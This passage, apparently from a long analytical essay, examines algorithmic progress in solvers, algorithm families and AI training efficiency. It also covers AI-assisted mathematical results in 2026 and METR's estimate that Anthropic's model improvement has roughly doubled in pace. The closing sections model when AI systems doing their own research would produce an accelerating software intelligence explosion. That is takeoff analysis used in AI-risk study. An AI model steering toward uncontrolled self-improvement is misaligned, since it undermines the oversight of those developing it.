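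The chess and factoring records have risen roughly linearly, but in units that make the growth look much smaller than it is. For numbers of record size, five or six extra digits roughly double the work of factoring with the best known method, so steady growth in digits means nearly exponential growth in the work that record-setters can manage. Computing power rose 10,000-fold over the same two decades, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from better methods.

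Progress seems to speed up only in the SAT record. On industrial and handcrafted problems, solving times fell by 13 percent a year between the 2007 and 2009 contests and by 36 percent a year between 2009 and 2011. Over the whole period they fell by 19 percent a year, which is above the range in Grace's summary. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and the 2011 contest used newer processors, though Grace doubts that they explain the whole difference.

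Solving times fell faster for hard SAT problems than for easy ones, by 24 percent a year on problems that had taken over 100 seconds and by 9 percent on those that had taken less than one. As Grace points out, this suggests that progress on any given problem slows as the problem becomes easy. A contest that keeps replacing its easy problems with hard ones could then show steady progress indefinitely.

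### Benchmarks chosen after the fact

Grace warns that people mostly write about algorithms that have improved a lot, so published examples probably show more progress than is typical. She trusts contests more than retrospective surveys, because the organisers choose the problems before they know the results. Measurable qualities such as speed may also improve faster than other qualities that users care about.

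Measured progress can depend heavily on which problem is chosen. In a retrospective survey, the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva collected problems to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 16,000-fold speedup in two years followed by an 11-fold speedup in five. Another remained unsolved throughout, so someone who looked only at that problem would see no progress.

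The figure for mixed integer programming has the same weakness, since Grace included the field after hearing about its rapid progress. Hernandez and Brown add that the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. They also note a bias in the other direction, because the benchmark stopped each run at a time limit. Early solvers probably reached that limit more often, which made them look better than they were.

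### Optimization solvers since 2001

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares the fastest commercial solver for each problem from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020, running both on the same computer. The new solvers were about 50 times as fast at mixed integer programming (22 percent a year). At linear programming, the simpler version without whole-number requirements, they were about nine times as fast (12 percent a year). Computers became about 20 times as fast over the same period.

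A rate of 22 percent a year is far below the annual doubling that Grace reported. Growth may have slowed, but the studies also measured different things. The table lists the average speedups from several studies of mixed integer programming and the equivalent annual rates. Koch and colleagues summarise the first three, which all test the solver CPLEX. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites the fourth estimate.

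| Study | Period | Speedup from algorithms | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby and others | 1997 to 2002 | 12 | 64% |
| Lodi | 1991 to 2007 | 68 | 30% |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | 2002 to 2012 | 4.7 | 17% |
| Estimate in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* | 1991 to 2015 | 780,000 | 76% |
| Koch and colleagues | 2001 to 2020 | 50 | 22% |

These figures can't all describe the same process. If solvers became 68 times as fast by 2007 and 780,000 times as fast by 2015, they must have improved more than 11,000-fold in eight years, and nothing else in the table suggests that they did.

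Much of the disagreement probably comes from problems that the old solver never finished. Koch and colleagues show that changing how these problems are counted can produce almost any speedup. With a time limit of one hour, and unfinished problems counted as taking exactly an hour, the new solvers are 37 times as fast. With a 24-hour limit, they are 335 times as fast, or 8,125 times if each unfinished problem counts as 100 times the limit. The implied growth rate ranges from 20 to 57 percent a year, even though the solvers and problems are the same.

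Koch and colleagues therefore based their factor of 50 only on problems that both generations could solve within a day. That figure excludes what they consider the most impressive progress. In a standard collection of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve, even with a day of computing on a modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these.

"Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020" describes a typical life cycle for a hard problem. The problem first becomes solvable, almost always because of a better algorithm. Better algorithms and hardware then make it steadily faster to solve until it is easy, after which only hardware helps. For example, nobody could solve a huge linear program released in 2008 until April 2009, when it took 139 days. About a decade later it took 16.5 hours, though on a much larger computer.

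The two CPLEX studies on either side of 2002 are the best evidence of a slowdown, with the rate of improvement falling from 64 to 17 percent a year. However, they used different sets of problems, and the later study understates progress because the old solver ran out of time on 732 of the 2,928 problems. The solver record is compatible with steady or slowing growth but gives little support to acceleration.

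Modern optimization solvers are a good example of accumulated parts, and the way they have improved counts against a strong recombination loop. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes their progress to decades of small improvements in many components, with no single technique explaining the gains. Koch and colleagues find that the components interact: removing some variables from a problem before solving it can let another step remove more. But when they turn off one component, others often make up part of the loss. They also find that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last, although every release still brings significant gains.

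Progress has continued since 2020. No leading solver used graphics processors then, but developers now increasingly use them for linear programs. More companies also make solvers now. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists products from Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo released since 2019, some of which rank among the fastest. If solvers keep improving at the same rate, it may be partly because more people are working on them.

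### Old SAT solvers on new computers

In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider updated the record of progress in SAT solving with what they called a "time leap challenge", as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes. They ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms improved performance about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

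Hardware improved greatly in that time, so this is strong evidence that SAT solvers kept improving well after the first large gains of the 1990s. It doesn't show whether progress was speeding up, because comparing two dates gives only the average rate between them.

### A survey of 113 algorithm families

Solvers and chess programs are unusual because they have attracted decades of commercial or competitive effort. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson tried to cover important algorithms in general. They used 57 textbooks to identify 113 families of algorithms, each addressing a single problem, and traced their history through 1,137 research papers. Choosing families from textbooks avoids picking only those that improved quickly, though textbooks may be more likely to include problems on which researchers have made progress.

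Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered its family's worst-case time complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. By this standard, the 113 original algorithms received 163 improvements, or 1.44 each on average. About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved so much that people could use the algorithms in new ways.

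Whether algorithms outpaced hardware depends on problem size. Suppose an algorithm family moves from a method that takes n² steps to one that takes n × log₂(n) steps, where n is the number of data points. The table compares the resulting speedup with the speedup from 40 years of hardware that doubles in speed every two years.

| Data points | Gain from the algorithm | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|
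| 1,000 | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 1 million | 50,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1 billion | 33 million times | 1 million times |

Sherry and Thompson found that 30 to 43 percent of algorithm families improved at least as fast as hardware on moderately large problems. On sufficiently large problems, the typical family did too. An average rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a stated problem size.

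Their measure, worst-case complexity, also misses many practical gains. Koch and colleagues report little theoretical progress behind the ninefold gain in linear programming, which came largely from better preprocessing and faster low-level calculations.

### How rare jumps produce a smooth curve

Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as large but infrequent, whereas Grace found mostly small improvements that formed fairly smooth curves. The findings differ partly because many of Grace's curves average over many problems. Hernandez and Brown give this averaging as one reason the solver record looks so steady.

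Suppose each of 100 algorithm families has a 2 percent chance every year of becoming ten times as fast. A typical family stays flat for decades and then jumps. But the group as a whole has about 20 jumps in an average decade, usually between 16 and 24. The geometric mean of their speeds, the kind of average that most solver studies use, grows by about 4.7 percent a year (10^0.02 ≈ 1.047). With 1,000 families, the number of jumps in a decade typically varies by only 7 percent, so the curve looks even smoother.

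The growth rate depends heavily on the type of average. In the same example, the ordinary mean of the speeds would grow by about 18 percent a year, because a few families that jump two or three times dominate it.

No family in this example uses ideas from another, so a smooth exponential curve can appear without recombination between fields. A recombination loop would make jumps more likely over time. If the chance of a jump rose from 2 to 10 percent, the geometric mean would grow by about 26 percent a year instead of 4.7. More researchers, or better ones, could have the same effect.

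### The burst of results in 2026

The chance of a jump clearly rose in 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 AI-produced mathematical results on 6 October. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic form of SAT needs exponential time in the worst case.

Other results concern algorithms for networks. In June, five researchers showed that computers with enough parallel processors can solve bipartite matching, which means pairing off the members of two groups, extremely quickly. This had been an open question since the 1980s (Aaronson, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, 2026). In November, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) gave a nearly linear-time method for finding shortest routes. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra helped develop some of the proofs. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel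 Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) credits discussions with GPT-6 Astra for the ideas behind two of its theorems.

The best-documented case is the minimum spanning tree problem. Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns. Any method must read all m possible links, so no method can run faster than linear time, meaning a number of steps proportional to m.

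In 1995, researchers found a linear-time method for the minimum spanning tree problem that makes random choices. The best proven bound for a method without randomness, from 2000, was proportional to m × α, where m is the number of connections in the network and α is a function that grows so slowly that it is at most about 4 for any network that could physically exist. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm that is as fast as any non-random method can be, up to a constant factor, although nobody knew how fast that was.

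Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) settled the question on 23 November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Zadeh (2026) explains in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* that their proof combines a new result with an older one. The new result is that a number of cost comparisons proportional to m is always enough to find the tree. The older result, by Pettie and Ramachandran, turns any such bound on comparisons into a bound on running time.

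This is a very clear case of recombination, since a 24-year-old result became much more valuable once a missing part existed. Fink and colleagues found the same pattern in software tools. The case also shows that a theoretical advance may matter little in practice. Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm must have run in linear time all along, so the proof did not make it any faster. Even compared with the bound from 2000, the theoretical saving is at most a factor of about 4, ignoring constant factors.

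Those constants were large at first. Zadeh reports that the first explicit bound, by Eriksson, was 944 comparisons per link. Before the end of November, Zadeh had cut this to 5.824, a 160-fold improvement in about a week, partly by adapting a step from the new proof and combining it with heaps, a standard way of storing earlier comparisons for reuse. But Zadeh also proved that some networks need more than 1.641 comparisons per link, so no later method can improve the worst-case bound by more than a factor of about 3.5.

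### Why the burst doesn't identify its cause

Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Their own work was to check the proof and then simplify it. They used GPT-6.2 Astra, which had only recently come out. The most obvious explanation for the burst is therefore that a new and very capable model that could generate research ideas became available in many fields at once. In the example with 100 families, this would raise the chance of a jump in every family, even if no new result helped with any other.

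Progress on these problems was slow before 2026, even though researchers had long been combining old ideas, so the old ideas in the new proofs don't by themselves explain why the pace changed. The new proofs also vary in how much they rely on earlier work. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, discusses a proof that colouring the plane takes at least six colours if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. The proof modifies a known concept, measurable colourings, and uses it in a new way. By contrast, Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a "completely new bizarre code".

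The dates are also a poor guide to the pace of discovery, because OpenAI released its 372 results together. Lists of solved problems also leave out the failures. Without knowing how many problems the models attempted and how much compute they used, we can't tell whether each success became easier to achieve or the models made far more attempts.

Zadeh's paper is better evidence for a loop, because it used part of a new proof to get another result within days. But one short chain of results on one problem is weak evidence about the whole field. A more direct test would be to run the same model twice on the same set of unsolved problems with the same compute, once with access to the autumn's results and once without. If recombination caused much of the acceleration, the model should solve noticeably more problems with access to those results.

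## Growth patterns in AI training efficiency

AI researchers have two main ways to estimate how fast training becomes more efficient. One tracks how much compute models need to reach a fixed score as methods improve. The other fits a formula to many models, relating each model's performance to its compute and release date. Both methods usually assume exponential growth, so the rate they give can't show whether progress is accelerating. Researchers need separate tests for that, such as comparing growth rates before and after a particular date.

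### Tracking a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown applied the first method to image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a leading design from 2012, as the fixed score. By 2019, the best design needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet to reach that score. Epoch AI reports that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The factor of 44 compares only two dates, so the annual rate assumes the same percentage gain every year.

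The measured efficiency gain also depends on the target accuracy. Suppose an old design needs 10 units of compute to reach 60 percent accuracy, 100 units to reach 70 percent and 10,000 to reach 80 percent, while a new design needs 5, 20 and 80 units. The new design is then 2 times as efficient at 60 percent accuracy, 5 times at 70 percent and 125 times at 80 percent. Epoch AI found that the choice of benchmark and target score could change the estimated pace of progress by about a factor of ten.

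### Fitting a formula to many models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* used the second method on a collection of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, its formula predicts a model's loss from N, the number of parameters, and D, the amount of training text:

loss = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β.

Here t is the release date in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The factors e^(at) and e^(bt) make a newer model perform as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really has. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so training efficiency grows at a rate of a + b. In the main estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

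Since a and b are constants, the formula assumes exponential growth. The paper compared about 90 versions, including some in which α and β changed over time, so that the efficiency gain depended on the size of the model and its training set. These versions explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation in held-out data, and the chosen version explained about 91 percent. The data therefore don't show whether the efficiency gain depended on scale.

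The paper also tested for a single change in the growth rate, using cutoff years from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff. The difference was large for the 2017 cutoff, the year the Transformer was introduced, and slight for the others. There were too few models to rule out a moderate acceleration.

Extending these estimates from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. No comparison in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, partly because nobody trained the early designs with close to modern amounts of compute. The smooth curve also hides uneven progress. By the paper's estimate, the Transformer alone increased efficiency about 7-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

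### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. The paper gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores about 50 percent when the two are equal and more when the benchmark is easier, much as Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

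On this scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b.

F is the compute, k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b covers everything else, including methods and data. Ho and colleagues measured k within families of Meta's Llama models because the members of each family share a training recipe. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

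The estimated growth rate is very sensitive to k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, from Llama 3.1 alone a factor of 20, and from all models together a factor of 2.7. The formula also assumes that a gain is equally large at every scale of compute, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

They also tried the fixed-score method, drawing lines through models of similar capability that used less and less compute. Across ten levels of capability, the estimated efficiency gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Short gaps between models can produce absurd rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

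Another fixed-score estimate, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), puts the gain between 2023 and 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho, who also led the two studies above, reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

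| Source | Models covered | Method | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Fixed score | 1.7 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language, 2012–2023 | Formula | 2.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language, mostly 2023–2025 | Formula | 6 times (2.7 to 20 in other versions) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language, mostly 2023–2025 | Fixed score | About 10 times (2 to 400) |
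| MIRI | Language, 2023–2025 | Fixed score | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI | Language, recent | Judgement | 10 times (2 to 50) |

The studies in the table measured different things, so the rise in their estimates may not mean that progress accelerated. The 2.7 estimate covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The later estimates include some gains from post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. They also use problem-solving benchmarks instead of loss. When Ho and colleagues changed the method but kept the same models, their estimates varied by more than the difference between most rows.

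OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this simple comparison that training efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which is lower than its best guess.

### How companies' choices can distort the rate

Estimates from existing models can also be biased because AI companies choose how much compute and data to use. The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats all models released at the same time as having equally good methods, but some companies have better methods than others, and this may affect how much data they use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the estimated rate of progress could then be much too high or much too low.

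Suppose each doubling of data adds 4 points to a model's score, and each year's better methods add another 4. A year of better methods is then worth one doubling of data. Now suppose company A's methods are worth 2 points more than company B's, so A uses half as much data. B's model still scores 2 points higher. An analyst who can't see the difference in methods would conclude that a doubling of data adds only 2 points.

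If companies also double their data every year, scores rise by 8 points a year. The analyst attributes 2 of these points to data and the other 6 to better methods. At 2 points per doubling, 6 points look like three doublings of data. Better methods therefore seem to make data 8 times as effective each year, although the true factor is 2.

The bias reverses if the company with better methods uses twice as much data as its rival. Doubling the data then seems to add 6 points, which leaves only 2 for better methods. Those 2 points look equivalent to a third of a doubling, or an efficiency gain of 26 percent a year.

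Whitfill thinks companies with better methods might use less data, because they need less to stay ahead, or more, because they may also be good at collecting it. One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. In controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, β is about 0.37, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated it at about 0.04. If selection bias explained the whole difference, the growth rate would be overstated about ninefold. Correcting for this would reduce the paper's overall estimate from 2.7 times a year to about 12 percent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

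Whitfill also ran simulations in which the true rate was 45 percent a year. The estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between method quality and amount of data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

Ho and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring k within families of models that share a recipe, but this leaves only twelve models for estimating how much compute helps. Experiments that assign methods or compute at random, as Whitfill suggests, would be more reliable.

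A constant bias would change the estimated rate of progress without creating a false acceleration. But if the leading companies went from using more data than their rivals to using less, the estimated rate would rise over time even if the true rate stayed the same.

### How much of the gain is better data

An efficiency gain of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with how little some designs have changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, but Epoch AI points out that the two are not very different as algorithms. One explanation, from Gundlach and colleagues, is that much of the measured gain comes from growth in compute. The other explanation is better data.

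Epoch AI's essay summarises Millidge's case for data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now process their data heavily and use AI models to write some of it for the tasks they care about. Companies also pay a great deal for data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025.

Individual examples show that data can make a large difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in a training set of the same size reduced the model's uncertainty about the next token in Wikipedia articles from the equivalent of 8.3 equally likely choices to 5.6. This result exaggerates the general benefit because the added text resembled the test text. Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger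 model, BERT, with 3 percent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

However, distillation doesn't seem to explain the fast rates in the Rosetta Stone study. Ho and colleagues estimated an efficiency gain of 6 times a year when they excluded distilled models and about 5 times when they included them. Developers don't always disclose distillation, so the first estimate may still include some distilled models. Neither this check nor the formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* can separate gains due to better data from gains due to better use of the same data.

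Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress in language models into five kinds, which efficiency figures often mix together or leave out:

| Kind of change | Example | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | New optimizers | The Transformer, then perhaps 10 times since 2018 (about 30 percent a year) |
| Handling longer texts | Attention methods that need less memory | Important, but hard to quantify |
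| Fitting software to hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic | Large gains, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important, size unknown |
| New abilities | Reasoning, handling images | Not measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes also suspects that some estimates count the same gain twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but slow connections between them reduce their average speed from 60 to 40 percent of the maximum. Its engineers then bring the speed back to 60 percent. The company can now do twice as many calculations as before, but someone who multiplied a 2-fold gain from chips by a 1.5-fold gain from software would get a 3-fold gain. Byrnes thinks this may partly explain why Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that progress was about 4-fold a year.

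As a check, Byrnes split the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 with nanochat into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from core methods, 2.5 from fitting software to hardware, and 8 from data (6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600). Byrnes chose these figures to be plausible and did not measure them separately. On this split, data contributed the most, and core methods improved by only about 26 percent a year.

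Of the parts of progress, core methods best fit the idea of recombination. If Byrnes is roughly right, they have improved about as fast as mixed integer programming, which Koch and colleagues found improved 22 percent a year. The much higher headline rates would then be weak evidence of how quickly new ideas build on old ones.

### Signs of acceleration in 2024

On Ho and colleagues' scale, a straight line over time means exponential growth in effective compute, and a steeper line means a higher percentage growth rate. The scale is therefore useful for detecting acceleration, but it combines growth in actual compute with improvements in methods and data.

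Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with a single change of slope to the most capable models. The best fit put the change in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase. However, the method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

METR's measure of "time horizons" also points to a speed-up in 2024. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Its doubling time fell from about seven months to four. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures depend on benchmarks. The essay *General capability* suggests that a shared measurement flaw may explain both accelerations.

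If the acceleration was real, one likely cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was also a reasoning model. But the estimated start of the acceleration came several months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

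A single major invention might raise capability once or make the trend steeper from then on, whereas a feedback loop would make the trend bend upwards continuously. Epoch AI has fitted seven curves to trends in capability, including a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several that bend upwards. None is hyperbolic, and the steepest is an exponential, which on this scale would mean that effective compute grows much faster than exponentially.

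### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

The most detailed evidence on recent acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

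The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

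Including models from all developers reduces the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison misleading.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The company's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

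Doubling the pace on this kind of scale squares the yearly growth factor, so if effective compute was growing tenfold a year, it would now grow a hundredfold. Software's contribution may also have more than doubled. If growth in compute and better software each provided half of the earlier progress, and compute's contribution stayed the same, software's contribution would have to triple for the total to double.

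Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other evidence from Anthropic is consistent with it. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

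METR's baseline period starts around the time of the break that Ho and colleagues found. If both accelerations are real, the pace has almost quadrupled since early 2024 (1.95 × 1.9 ≈ 3.7). This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models and benchmarks, but it is still much better evidence of acceleration than anything in the data up to 2023.

### What could have caused the speed-up

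Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Compute could still be a cause, because companies also use it to test new ideas.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, then without that help it would be about 1.2 times what it was before. METR calls the 80 percent figure very uncertain and thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

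Programming records suggest that AI plays a large role, though code is only one part of research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher accomplishes. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged code representing very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

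Hiring could explain part of the rest. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a company could double its pace by doubling its research staff, which a fast-growing company can do in a year or two. METR examined Anthropic's staffing data before making its estimate, which leaves only about a fifth of the acceleration for hiring and all other causes besides AI.

Better data probably contributed to progress in 2025. In a February essay, Epoch AI notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than methods whose gains grow with compute. But data can explain an *acceleration* only if data quality began to improve faster. AI assistance could have caused that too, since models now write some of the training data for their successors.

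Recombining ideas would also speed up progress, but AI assistance fits the timing better. From 2012 to 2023, AI did little of the research. The stock of ideas kept growing, but progress sped up only slightly, if at all. The timing doesn't rule out recombination, because the TAP equation can produce a sudden takeoff after a long steady period. But it would be a coincidence if that takeoff happened just as AI began to do much of the research.

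Recombination and AI assistance may also operate together. An AI model that suggests an experiment may be combining published methods, and a team with many such models can try more combinations faster. Progress would then accelerate because of the extra research labour, even if new ideas did not make later ones easier to find.

Any company can combine published ideas, so a growing stock of them should help all developers. If Anthropic really has sped up more than the others, the extra acceleration must come from something it doesn't share, such as its internal models, its data or its unpublished methods. Of these, only unpublished methods would support the idea that recombination is responsible.

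## Whether each advance makes the next one harder

Steady growth in software efficiency can hide a shrinking gain per researcher if companies keep hiring. Economists account for this with a knowledge production function, an equation that relates progress to research effort and to the progress already made:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, often measured by the number of researchers, and the constant c reflects how productive researchers are in general. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.68 if λ is 0.75, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

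The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects the pace of new progress when research effort stays fixed. It is positive if past ideas help on balance, because researchers have more ideas to recombine and better tools, and negative if they hinder, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains in AI that get used up. Developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and they have already corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

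| φ | Pace of progress after A doubles | Percentage growth after A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as fast | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 0.7 times as fast |
| 0 | Unchanged | Half as fast |
| −1 | Half as fast | A quarter as fast |

With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth slows whenever φ is below 1, even if past ideas help researchers find new ones. Many papers therefore use β, which equals 1 − φ and measures how quickly percentage gains get harder.

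If β is positive, research effort must keep growing to sustain a steady percentage growth rate. The growth rate is proportional to R^λ / A^β, which stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio, λ/(1 − φ), is called the returns to research, or r. For example, if λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, r is 2, so research effort growing 5 percent a year supports software growth of about 10 percent a year. r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

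### When software does its own research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so each doubling of their efficiency lets twice as many of them run. Eth and Davidson work through two cases in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In both, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the first case, and 1.5 times as many in the second.

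| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the workforce can't keep up and progress fades. If each takes only 50% more papers, research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Progress then accelerates, and the total wait is at most eight months, however many doublings there are.

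The boundary is a doubling of the work needed, which corresponds to r = 1. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The boundary is r = 1 for any λ. Replacing R with a multiple of A in the equation makes dA/dt proportional to A^(λ + φ), so growth accelerates if λ + φ > 1, which is equivalent to r > 1.

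Progress that is slowing can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings would raise efficiency about 30-fold in a little under a year.

The threshold of 1 also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two further elasticities that measure how strongly AI capabilities respond to efficiency and how strongly research effort responds to capabilities. If doubling efficiency raised effective research effort by only 50%, r would have to exceed 1.7 for growth to accelerate.

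### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which covers fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. According to the summary in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), maintaining the same rate of progress in these fields has taken substantially more research over time.

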